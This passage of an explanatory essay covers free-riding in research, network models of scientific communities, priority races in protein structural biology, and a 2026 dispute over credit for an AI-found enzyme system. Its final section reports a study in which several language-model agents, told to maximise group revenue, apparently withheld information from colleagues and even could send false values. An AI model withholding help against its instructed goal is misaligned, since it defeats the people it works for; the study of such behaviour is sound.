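Until that happens, p falls. If the two laboratories together put K laboratories' worth of time into the new method, Bayes's rule gives

dp/dt = −K · λ · p(1 − p)

where λ is the breakthrough rate, here 0.1 a year. Ten years of work without a result, no matter who does it, bring p down from 0.5 to 0.27.

A laboratory that works alone should abandon the new method when p falls to 1/3. While it uses the method, it gives up 1 a year in standard results and brings in 2p on average, a net loss of 1 − 2p. It also has a chance of 0.1p a year of a breakthrough, which would permanently raise its income from 1 to 2. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that increase is worth 10 today, so the expected gain is p. The loss equals the gain when 1 − 2p = p, which gives p = 1/3. If A and B belong to one institute, a breakthrough raises two incomes, so the gain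 is 2p and the institute should continue until p falls to 1/4.

Keller and colleagues give the general formula for N players acting jointly:

p*_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

Here s is the safe payoff, g is the average payoff of a good risky option, and μ is the discount rate divided by the breakthrough rate. With μ = 1, s = 1 and g = 2, this comes to 1/(N + 2), which matches the calculation above. A laboratory that cared only about this year's output would stop much earlier, at s/g, which is 1/2 here.

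Players who act separately all stop at the same belief as a single player would, however many there are. The table shows the resulting loss, starting from p = 0.5. The last two columns give the probability that the laboratories never find out that a sound method is sound.

| Laboratories | Stopping belief, separately | Stopping belief, jointly | Sound method missed, separately | Sound method missed, jointly |
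|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 50% | 9% |

Ten laboratories acting separately do about seven years of work on the new method in total, no more than one laboratory would do alone. If they acted jointly, they would do 24 years of work before giving up.

### How free-riding slows the search

Separate laboratories also reach the stopping point more slowly. Keller and colleagues assume that each player's choice depends only on the current belief, and prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all players follow the same plan. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own plan. In the example, A and B both start by working full-time on the new method. After about ten and a half months without a result, p has fallen to 0.456, and each starts returning time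 to the standard method. When p reaches 0.4, each spends only 14 per cent of its time on the new method, and this share shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1/3.

At p = 0.4, a laboratory working alone would still be working on the new method full-time. A and B together do about 27 per cent of that work, so adding a second laboratory has slowed the search. Neither laboratory is worse off, because each saves on costs. Measured from the start, a laboratory alone can expect an average of 1.125 a year, A and B can expect 1.147 each, and two laboratories run jointly can expect 1.192 each. Free-riding therefore wastes about two thirds of what each could have gained from having the other.

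Taking turns helps. Keller and colleagues describe equilibria in which one player experiments while the other free-rides, and then they swap. If they swap a finite number of times, the player with the last turn knows nobody will follow, so it stops at a belief of 1/3, as it would have alone. The players still reach that belief faster than if both had cut back gradually. If they swap infinitely often, in shorter and shorter turns, there is no last turn, and each player has a reason to do its share because the other will then do the next one. They can then get as close as they like to the joint stopping belief of 1/4, but they do so too slowly because only one of them works on the new method at a time in the later stages.

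Bolton and Harris found that an "encouragement effect" counteracts free-riding. A player may experiment more now because good news would lead others to run trials it can learn from. This can't happen in the example, because the only news that would encourage B is a breakthrough, after which A has nothing left to learn from B. In Bolton and Harris's own model, encouragement is possible because good and bad news both arrive gradually. According to *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010), encouragement requires that the pioneer's trials make others more likely to try the risky option later, and that those later trials be useful to the pioneer. Research in which one positive result settles the question is therefore most exposed to free-riding.

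### Waiting and racing

When A and B shared a telescope, perfect reports ended their conflict because using the telescope cost nothing. The laboratories' reports are also perfect, and each laboratory has what amounts to a possession goal. But each laboratory has to pay for the trials it runs, so perfect reports give it a reason to leave the trials to the other.

Existence goals would not solve this by themselves. If A and B each want somebody to know, but each cares more about its own losses than the other's, each still prefers the other to do the trials. They carry on to 1/4 only if each counts the other's losses and gains as its own. An agent can thus have an agent-neutral interest in knowledge and an agent-relative interest in who does the trials. Own-discovery goals remove the reason to wait, because B's breakthrough does not satisfy A's goal, but then each has to do all the work itself.

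Priority goals have the opposite effect to possession goals. Suppose the first laboratory to get a result patents the method and the other has to keep using the standard one. A now gains nothing from letting B go first, and loses its chance if B succeeds, so both work full-time on the new method until p falls to 1/3. If there is also a prize for being first, worth as much as the method itself, each laboratory's gain from a trial doubles and both continue until p falls to 1/4. With a larger prize, they would continue past the point where a joint institute would stop. Credit for discoveries can work like such a prize, so it may correct free-riding or lead laboratories to experiment for too long.

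Neither laboratory values knowledge for its own sake in any of these cases. They want to know whether the method is sound because they could then earn more, and they stop experimenting while they still think there is a one-in-three chance that it is, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. Orseau's information-seeking agent would continue unless it had something more informative to do, because its goal doesn't take lost output into account.

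### Can a community share too much?

If A and B belonged to one institute, neither would gain by waiting, but they still might do better not to tell each other everything. Zollman (2007) argued in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results. He based this on a computer simulation, which Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) explain with a story about clinicians in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*

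An old drug works half the time. A new one works with probability 0.501, but the clinicians know only that the figure is either 0.501 or 0.499. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In each round, every clinician treats 1,000 patients, using the new drug if that belief is above 0.5 and the old one otherwise. Clinicians then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. They learn nothing from using the old drug, because they already know how well it works. If they all give up on the new drug, they get no more evidence about it and keep prescribing the worse one.

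Zollman compared several networks of three to ten clinicians. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results, while in a cycle each clinician sees only those of two neighbours. Communities with more connections settled on one drug faster, but they also settled on the wrong one more often. An unlucky run of results in a complete network reaches everybody at once and can lead them all to abandon the new drug. In a cycle, only two neighbours see it, so somebody elsewhere is likely to keep prescribing the new drug and to produce the evidence that later persuades the others to return to it.

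Each of these clinicians always prescribes whatever looks better today, the same rule that made the short-sighted laboratory stop at 1/2. None of them free-rides or hides anything. A clinician who cared about future patients would sometimes keep testing the new drug at a belief below 0.5, as the single laboratory did until 1/3. Full communication is harmful here because it can bring everyone below 0.5 at the same time, when none of them is willing to test the drug again.

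### The critics' reply

Zollman claimed that the networks ranked in the same order at every setting of the simulation. Rosenstock and colleagues tested many more settings, running each at least 10,000 times, and found that the cycle's advantage was often too small to detect. With ten clinicians and 1,000 patients a round, the advantage was under 2 per cent when the new drug worked with probability 0.51, and gone at 0.525. It was larger when clinicians treated fewer patients per round, and smaller in larger communities. They never found a setting in this model where the complete network did better than the cycle.

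The first of these findings is easy to check with arithmetic. A batch of 1,000 patients on the new drug will include fewer than 500 successes about 46 per cent of the time if the true rate is 0.501, 25 per cent of the time if it is 0.51 and 5 per cent of the time if it is 0.525. A sparse network protects against such misleading batches, so it offers little benefit when they are rare.

The protection can also be very slow. With 100 clinicians and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network settled on the better drug in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. Whether the extra accuracy is worth the wait depends on what the clinicians want. The wrong drug means one fewer success per thousand patients, which matters little if they care about cures. If they want to know which drug is better, they might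 think the wait worthwhile, because being wrong is just as bad when the difference is small as when it is large.

Rosenstock and colleagues also point out that the remedy is odd, since it restricts the flow of data where good data are scarce. They would prefer researchers who are stubborn, keep testing both options, or insist on more data before settling a question. They support this with a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which agents sometimes try the option they think is worse. With eight agents, the cycle did better when they did this 5 per cent of the time, and the complete network did better when they did it 35 per cent of the time, though these differences too shrank once the better option was easier to recognise. I think this supports the view that the trouble lies in the unwillingness to experiment, and that communication only spreads it.

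Zollman (2009) had also argued earlier, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, that a community needs some members to keep working on the less popular option for a while. It can do this by limiting information or by starting with people who hold extreme beliefs. If it does both, the disagreement never ends. Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

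It also matters what the agents share. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates a dispute between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older theory that burning things release phlogiston. Eight agents could observe only how much gas a burning substance took up, which fits both theories, and eight could observe only that it gained mass, which favours oxygen. When the groups told each other only what they expected to observe under each theory, the gas observers kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. More communication helped in this case because one group had decisive evidence that the other lacked.

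### Tests with language models

Experiments with groups of language models have not settled whether sparse communication is better. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that moderately sparse networks gave the most accurate answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while very sparse and very dense ones did worse. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) found that extra links spread errors to more agents if every link carries the same number of messages, but found no evidence that an intermediate density works best. In simulations of up to 10,000 agents, *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that how well connected a population was did not explain its final state. For four of the eight models tested, populations confidently adopted false claims.

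These experiments are about passing on answers, whereas Zollman's clinicians had to collect evidence. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) comes closer to the clinicians' situation. Sixteen copies of a language model searched a grid of about 10,000 squares for the highest payoff over 15 rounds, and each copy saw the choices and payoffs of three neighbours. The networks differed only in how many steps information needed to cross them. Without further instructions, the copies chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 opening moves, so in the first round sixteen agents learned what one could have learned alone. One added sentence telling them to start at random raised their average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, over three times the difference between the best and worst networks. After random starts,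 networks that carried information faster did slightly better, even on the hardest grids.

The copies had little diversity for a sparse network to preserve. After random starts, they chose a square close to a neighbour's previous one 86 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people in an earlier experiment of the same design, and copying was only loosely related to payoff. Language models can also settle too early without any network. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model had 50 rounds to delegate tasks to either of two other agents. It typically committed to one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and never reconsidered.

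Ilami and Heydari (2026) studied free-riding more directly in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten copies of a small model played six games, and the experimenters varied how many of the others' past actions each copy could see. In a game where every player could contribute to a common fund or hold back, the group did best when the copies saw none of each other's actions, because those that could see others' low contributions imitated them. In a bandit game, where one agent's trial of an unknown option informed everyone, seeing more of the others' actions tended to raise the group's payoff. But the results of trials were public no matter how many actions the copies could see, so the comparison can't show whether they held back from trials in the hope that another copy would make them.

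## Scientists racing to be first

A laboratory that free-rides loses nothing when another laboratory makes the breakthrough, as long as it can use the result, but an academic scientist in the same position often does. Under the priority rule, most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, so people who all want to understand the same protein may still hope that their colleagues fail. Publication records show who published what and when, which has allowed economists to measure how the rule affects scientists and their work.

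### How the rule works

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that scientists who publish a finding give it away, since anyone may then use it, and keep only their recognition as its discoverers. He noticed that quarrels over priority often involved modest people, and that bystanders with nothing to gain joined in. He concluded that the quarrels came mainly from the high value science as an institution places on originality, rather than from vanity. A bystander who wants the true discoverer to get the credit, whoever that is, has an agent-neutral goal, while the two claimants have agent-relative goals because each wants the credit for himself.

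The fact itself is still non-rival, but by attaching the reward to being first, the rule makes people compete for a rival prize.

In *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explain why the priority rule is useful. Arrow had pointed out that information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge it until they have it. A scientist who wants credit has to reveal her finding to everyone, so the rule rewards both discovery and disclosure. Dasgupta and David also explain that the runner-up gets so little because, once the first paper is out, another team can't prove that it would have reached the result without reading it. Hill and Stein (2025) summarise this explanation in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*.

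### What second place costs

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein study structural biology, where a typical project is to find the three-dimensional shape of a known protein, as systems A and B set out to do at the beginning. Scientists usually grow the protein into crystals, fire x-rays at them and work out the structure from the pattern of scattered x-rays, which can take years. They can't normally patent the result, so credit is the main reward.

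Journals require scientists to deposit each protein structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it. The archive keeps the deposit secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If a team deposits a structure while a rival's deposit of the same or a very similar protein is still secret, the team must have finished without seeing the rival's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving just under 5 per cent of all projects. Scientists say that the team whose structure comes out first has "scooped" the other.

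In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data on an enzyme complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before the Leiden team. Irvine's structure came out in June, and its paper appeared in *Science*. Leiden's structure came out in August, with a paper in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology*, where the Leiden team acknowledged that its rival had found an essentially identical arrangement. Over five years, Irvine's paper received 52 citations and Leiden's received 39.

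Hill and Stein compare each loser only with the winner of its own race, so the importance of the protein can't explain the difference between them. The loser had already finished its work, so it would probably have published first if the winner hadn't existed. A famous laboratory might win more races and also attract more citations whatever it published, which would bias the comparison, but luck seems to decide most of these races. Teams from the top 50 universities make up 28 per cent of winners and 22 per cent of losers, but judging by the teams' past records, one would expect the winners to receive only about 6 per cent more citations. Adjusting for experience, location and university changes the results only slightly.

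| Outcome | Winners | Effect of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Team publishes a paper | 88% | 2.6 percentage points lower |
| Paper appears in a top-ten journal | 32% | 6 percentage points lower |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 21% lower |
| Paper is among the most-cited tenth | 15% | 3.6 percentage points lower |

The losing paper gets about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas in economic models of such races the loser usually gets nothing. Most of the gap arises because journal editors prefer new results. Between papers in the same journal, the gap is only about 4 per cent. But losing also reduces the attention scientists get for other work. Papers that losers published over the next five years received 20 per cent fewer citations than winners' papers, and for newcomers the difference was 34 per cent.

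Structural biologists greatly overestimate the danger of losing a race to publish. The 822 who answered a survey by Hill and Stein put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent, but the archive's records suggest 3 per cent. They expected the loser to get 59 per cent fewer citations than the winner, but the actual figure is 21 per cent. Multiplying the chance of losing by the citation penalty gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent of a paper's citations on the scientists' estimates, compared with about 0.6 per cent on the actual figures. Only 9 per cent of the people invited took part, and perhaps the most worried were the most willing to answer.

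### The case for rewarding only the first

Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that scientists who want credit may divide their work better than scientists who care only about the truth. If everyone judges the evidence the same way and follows the most promising method, they all choose the same one. A scientist who wants to be first has a reason to choose a method that fewer others are using.

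Suppose that ten laboratories want the structure of a protein, and they all agree that exactly one of two methods can work. It is X with a probability of 0.6 and Y with a probability of 0.4. A laboratory that uses the right method has a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. If n laboratories use X and the rest use Y, the chance that somebody finds the structure is

0.6 · (1 − 0.7ⁿ) + 0.4 · (1 − 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

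A laboratory with an own-discovery goal has an 18 per cent chance of success with X and a 12 per cent chance with Y, however many others use each method. All ten therefore choose X. But if they have priority goals, X becomes less attractive as more laboratories use it. When all ten use it, each has only a 5.8 per cent chance of being first, and any of them could raise this to 12 per cent by switching to Y. They stop switching when seven use X and three use Y, because no laboratory would then gain by changing methods.

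| Each laboratory wants | Use X | Use Y | Chance that somebody finds the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| to find the structure itself | 10 | 0 | 58% |
| to be the first to find it | 7 | 3 | 81% |
| somebody to find it | 6 | 4 | 83% |

The bottom row gives the best possible split, which laboratories with existence goals would reach if they could see where the others were working. When seven use X, the seventh adds 2.1 percentage points to the chance of success but would add 4.1 by moving to Y, so it moves. Kitcher's truth-seekers do badly because each chooses the method it thinks is best instead of the one where its own work would add most. Seeking credit makes up for this, but a real concern for the common aim would do slightly better.

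In practice, credit still has an advantage over a common aim. It influences people who care more about their careers than about the community, and it gives them a reason to do the work instead of waiting for somebody else to.

Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), defends rewarding only the first discoverer, which may seem the harshest part of the rule. A second discovery of the same fact adds little to what society knows, so giving the whole reward to the first discoverer keeps rewards in proportion to the benefit scientists bring. The rule also spreads laboratories between X and Y. If every laboratory that found the structure received the full prize, each would again have an 18 per cent chance of a prize with X and 12 per cent with Y, and all ten would choose X.

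This defence works only if later finders get much less credit than the first. In structural biology, they get 79 per cent as many citations. If credit is divided that way in the example, all ten laboratories use X, where each can expect about 0.15 of a full prize, compared with 0.12 for working alone on Y. No laboratory switches to Y unless later finders get less than about half of the winner's credit. At 41 per cent, the figure the surveyed biologists expected, one laboratory switches, and the chance of finding the structure rises from 58 to 70 per cent. The biologists' exaggerated fear of losing may therefore make discoveries more likely.

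Even a winner-takes-all prize doesn't always lead laboratories to try different methods. If X were 90 per cent likely to be the right method, all ten laboratories would use it, though it would be slightly better for two to try Y. Laboratories also need to know what others are working on to avoid crowding. Structural biologists usually have little idea who is working on the same protein, and most of those who lose a race find out only near the end.

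### Duplication and haste

Merton later collected 264 cases of scientists independently making the same discovery. Each case involves some duplicated effort, as does each of the 1,611 protein races. The effort isn't all wasted, because an independent result confirms the first one, but a planner would seldom seek that confirmation by having two teams work without knowing about each other.

Teams could avoid some of this duplication if they learned earlier that they had lost. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that learned of their defeat only after depositing. They tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does and use the winner's structure to help solve their own, which made their projects partly new.

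The other problem is that racing encourages haste. A team that has its data can publish quickly, or it can spend longer improving its model of the protein and risk losing the race. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predict that important proteins will attract more competitors, and that scientists will therefore rush the work that matters most.

To test this, they estimated how many citations each of about 20,000 new structures would attract, using only what scientists knew before anyone had solved it, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They call this estimate the protein's potential. They measured quality by how precise the x-ray data were and how well the structure fitted them, so a structure could be important and still score badly. Among ordinary laboratories, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60 per cent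 more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The difficulty of solving important proteins may explain some of the quality gap, but adjusting for the size of the molecule reduces the gap by only a tenth. Most of it also remains when Hill and Stein compare projects by the same senior scientist. They also compare ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups, which governments and others fund to solve a wide variety of proteins and release the results for general use. These groups have less to gain from being first because they publish papers about only a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four fifths for other teams.

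Quality falls by about 0.26 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential in the genomics groups, and by 0.65 in the others. If difficulty alone explained the decline, it should be equally steep in both. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because the genomics groups may also care somewhat about priority. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on important proteins, while other teams hurried. For the least important proteins, where there was little competition, both did work of similar quality.

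This comparison assumes that any hidden difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, which is uncertain because the genomics groups tend to choose smaller and simpler proteins. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Researchers in several fields expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when the project seemed more competitive.

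Hill and Stein treat the genomics groups as an approximation to a planner with an agent-neutral goal, who cares only about how much knowledge there is and not who produces it. Their study is therefore about as close as real data come to comparing agents that want a structure to be found with agents that want to be the first to find it.

Other scientists eventually improve most of the poor structures, but they usually have to repeat the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty in the cost of an experiment. One would have to weigh this cost against the benefit of having the first version sooner, since a rough structure of a new virus's protein may be more useful than a perfect one four months later.

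### Making it pay to share

Crystallographers have been unusually secretive because their results are expensive to produce and easy to copy. When the field was small, an honour system discouraged them from starting on a protein that a colleague was already working on. That system broke down as the field grew. The Protein Data Bank tried direct requests, public coaxing and prize draws to persuade scientists to share their structures. From the early 1990s, most journals made sharing a condition of publication, which worked much better because nobody could get credit without sharing.

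However, this rule applies only to finished work. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 per cent of structural biologists said that they rarely or never circulated a finding before a journal published it. Strevens has argued that scientists would all benefit from signing a contract that required everyone to share results along the way, but that each scientist who wants credit does better to keep his own results to himself. This would make sharing a prisoner's dilemma, like the sharing game between A and B.

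Thomas Boyer, in *Is a Bird in the Hand Worth Two in the Bush?* (2014), asked when a scientist should publish such an intermediate result. The answer depends on how difficult each step is and how much credit it earns. Suppose that A and B work equally fast on a project with two steps. Until they finish a step, they can expect it to take another year on average, however long they have already worked on it. Whoever publishes the final step first gets 10 units of credit, and whoever publishes the intermediate step first gets c. A has just completed the intermediate step and expects B to publish it as soon as B completes it.

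If A publishes, it receives c and has an even chance of winning the 10, so it can expect c + 5. If A keeps quiet until it has finished both steps, there is an even chance that it finishes before B has completed the intermediate step, in which case A gets c + 10. Otherwise B publishes and takes c, and A has an even chance of the 10. The value of keeping quiet is therefore

0.5 · (c + 10) + 0.5 · 5 = 0.5c + 7.5

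A should publish if c is more than 5. B is in the same position, so sharing is an equilibrium when c is above 5, and neither needs a contract or a sense of duty to keep sharing. If both share, someone completes the project after 12 months on average, compared with 15 months if both keep quiet until the end.

The threshold for c rises from 5 to 10 if the intermediate step takes twice as long. It falls to 1 with ten equally fast laboratories, because keeping quiet gives nine rivals the chance to claim c. If A is three times as fast as B, A should publish only when c exceeds 7.5, and B whenever it exceeds 2.5. A fast laboratory has less reason to share because it will probably win the final step anyway.

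Boyer similarly concludes that even selfish scientists should publish as they go when every step is equally hard and earns the same credit, but that waiting can be better when the steps differ. Remco Heesen, in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), uses a related model to argue, against Strevens, that the priority rule alone is often enough to make people share. "Communism" is Merton's name for the norm that scientific findings belong to everyone.

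Whether scientists share a partial result depends largely on whether it earns any credit. Structural biologists probably keep their x-ray data to themselves because the data alone earn almost none, so c is close to zero. If Heesen's argument is right, journals and funders could probably get them to share by giving credit for data, without changing what scientists want.

Some journals instead offer a grace period, during which they will still consider a paper from a team that has just lost a race. Teams then lose less by coming second, so they should rush less. But a grace period also rewards second place, which in the example of the ten laboratories removed the reason to try the less popular method.

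Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)Allocating Scientific Credit* (2011) that a community can sometimes do better by handing out credit unfairly. In their model, each scientist chooses a project and shares the credit with any others who succeed at it. If the credit for each project matches its importance, the scientists usually don't spread themselves across the projects in the best way. The community can correct this by giving some projects more credit than they deserve.

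The ten laboratories are an example, though they choose between methods rather than projects. If finding the structure with Y earned 10 per cent more credit than finding it with X, a fourth laboratory would switch to Y, giving the ideal split of six and four. But whoever sets the bonus has to know roughly how promising each method is. If the credit for Y were doubled, six laboratories would use it, and the chance of finding the structure would be about 81 per cent, no better than with equal credit.

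Kleinberg and Oren also show that it can help to favour some scientists over others. If all the credit goes to the most famous laboratory that finds the structure, a less famous one gets credit only when all the more famous ones fail. It should therefore choose the project they are most likely to leave unfinished. The two most famous laboratories choose X, the third prefers Y, and if the rest choose in order of fame, the laboratories also split six and four between X and Y.

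The Matthew effect, Merton's name for the extra credit that famous scientists receive, exists in structural biology. A well-known laboratory that beats an obscure one gets 65 per cent of their combined citations, but an obscure laboratory that beats a well-known one gets only 46 per cent. This could steer obscure laboratories towards other proteins if they knew what the famous ones were working on. They usually don't, so the effect is unfair to them and does little to benefit the community.

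### Who found the enzymes?

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic and a group at the University of Copenhagen came into conflict over credit for a finding made with AI. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that Claude, the company's AI model, had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Anthropic's scientists had asked it to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, and one reported a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. The company named the system ART.

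Anthropic has not shown what the system does. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the company's laboratory confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules, but did not confirm that the enzyme is active or uses them.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his account that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a company he had advised included them in a patent filing in 2023. His group calls the systems "jumbotrons" and has not published its work on them. But he had used Claude for years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper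 about jumbotrons. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had known about Mestre's work for years.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. It also claims less than the announcement's title might suggest. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that the company accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the pattern of repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had found the repeats too, more than a year before.

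Both accounts can be true. Copenhagen may have found the system first, and Anthropic may have been the first to announce the repeats. The priority rule normally gives credit to whoever makes a finding public, so a scientist who wants to be first can succeed and still not get the credit. Leiden, which had its data seven months before Irvine, was in a similar position.

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that its result was independent of Mestre's. Hill and Stein, by contrast, could assume that racing teams had not seen each other's structures, because the archive hid them from everyone. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's material, and he accepts that he can't show that it did. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he calls it more plausible that the company's scientists knew more beforehand, and gave Claude more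 direction, than the announcement implied, but he has not proved that either. Publishing the exact prompts and a full record of what the agents did would help settle both questions.

Other scientists disagree about how much of the work was Claude's. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks it is a real change that the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author came from the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

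None of this is evidence that Claude wanted credit, or even that it wanted to know, whatever it contributed. Its agents searched because people told them to, and one of them filed a report for people to read. Even the request for "new" examples need not have given the agents a goal of being first, since they could satisfy it by finding something missing from the published literature, even if someone already knew about it privately. The people and the company wanted to be first. Mestre has a dissertation and an unpublished paper at stake. Anthropic presents biology as a central part of its mission and is expected to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and when it credits Claude, it also advertises its product.

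A similar dispute arose a few weeks earlier. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* describes suspicions that OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, drew on the ideas of two Spanish mathematicians. As in the enzyme case, the complaint is about what a company did with other people's work, and does not depend on its AI having any interest in the outcome.

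Such suspicions, even if unfounded, can affect what scientists share. Scientists get no credit for telling an AI system about an unpublished result, so those who think doing so might help a competitor have a reason to keep quiet unless the system's help is worth the risk. Structural biologists already overestimate their chance of losing a race by a factor of nine. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving these tools unpublished results, and Mestre is moving his projects from Claude to open-source models.

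## Language-model agents that withhold information they could share for free

Scientists who keep a result to themselves usually have something to lose by sharing it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested groups of language models that had nothing to lose by sharing information. The researchers told every agent to maximise total revenue. The best group achieved almost 80 per cent of the maximum possible revenue and the worst only 6 per cent. The researchers concluded that several of the models had deliberately withheld information.

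### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten copies of one model play the employees of an invented company. At the start they hold 100 pieces of information in total, such as a department's budget or the sales figures for a quarter. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces, drawn at random. An agent that has all four can submit the task and earn $10,000. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece.

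The game lasts 20 rounds, and each agent takes one turn per round. During its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit tasks any number of times. It keeps a copy of any piece it sends. It can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task and costs the sender nothing.

The best strategy is for each agent to ask for everything it lacks, send everything others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it can. A task then takes two rounds, one for asking and one for submitting, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 10 · 2 · 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program following this strategy averaged 204, slightly more than 200 because the agents gradually collect pieces they need again later.

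Let R_A be the revenue from the tasks that A submits, and W the total revenue of all ten agents. W is an agent-neutral goal, which the researchers gave to every agent, while R_A is agent-relative. If B asks A for a piece of information, sending it can raise R_B and therefore W, but R_A stays the same. An agent that cares about W should always send it, and so should a team reasoner. An agent that cares only about R_A has no reason to send it or to refuse, and Orseau's agents could face the same kind of tie.

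Yadav and colleagues call the difference between W and R_A the "instruction-utility gap". "Utility" may be too strong, since nobody pays the agents. R_A is a number next to A's name on a revenue board that all the agents can see, and the researchers never told A to increase it. If A tries to increase it anyway, A either learned to do so in training or inferred from the setting that it should.

### What the groups achieved

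The eight models date from 2025, and newer models now perform better. The table gives averages, mostly over five runs. Output is a percentage of the 204 tasks that perfect play would complete. The second column shows the percentage of requests that agents answered truthfully in normal runs. It can exceed 100 per cent because it also counts pieces of information that nobody had asked for. The last two columns come from a test described below.

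| Model | Output, normal run | Requests answered, normal run | Output, automatic requests | Output, automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 108% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 95% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 52% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 45% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 66% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 60% | 15% | 95% |
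| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 77% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 is more capable than o3-mini, but its group completed only a third as many tasks. The gap is much too large to be chance, and it persisted when the researchers changed the game to 10 or 30 rounds or doubled the number of agents.

Yadav and colleagues make the wider claim that capability does not predict cooperation, but their sample of eight models is too small to establish this. They measured capability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and found a correlation of 0.16 with output. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with more capable models being either much more or much less cooperative.

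Output is also a poor measure of how willing agents are to share. If an agent lacks four pieces of information and each arrives with a probability of 0.6, all four arrive only 13 per cent of the time. The agent can ask again in the next round, but modest withholding can still greatly reduce output.

Part of o3's loss was unrelated to sharing, because its agents submitted only 45 per cent of the tasks for which they already had all the information they needed. If they had submitted all of these, they would have completed about 77 tasks instead of 34, nearly as many as GPT-5-mini's 79.

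### Automating one side of the exchange

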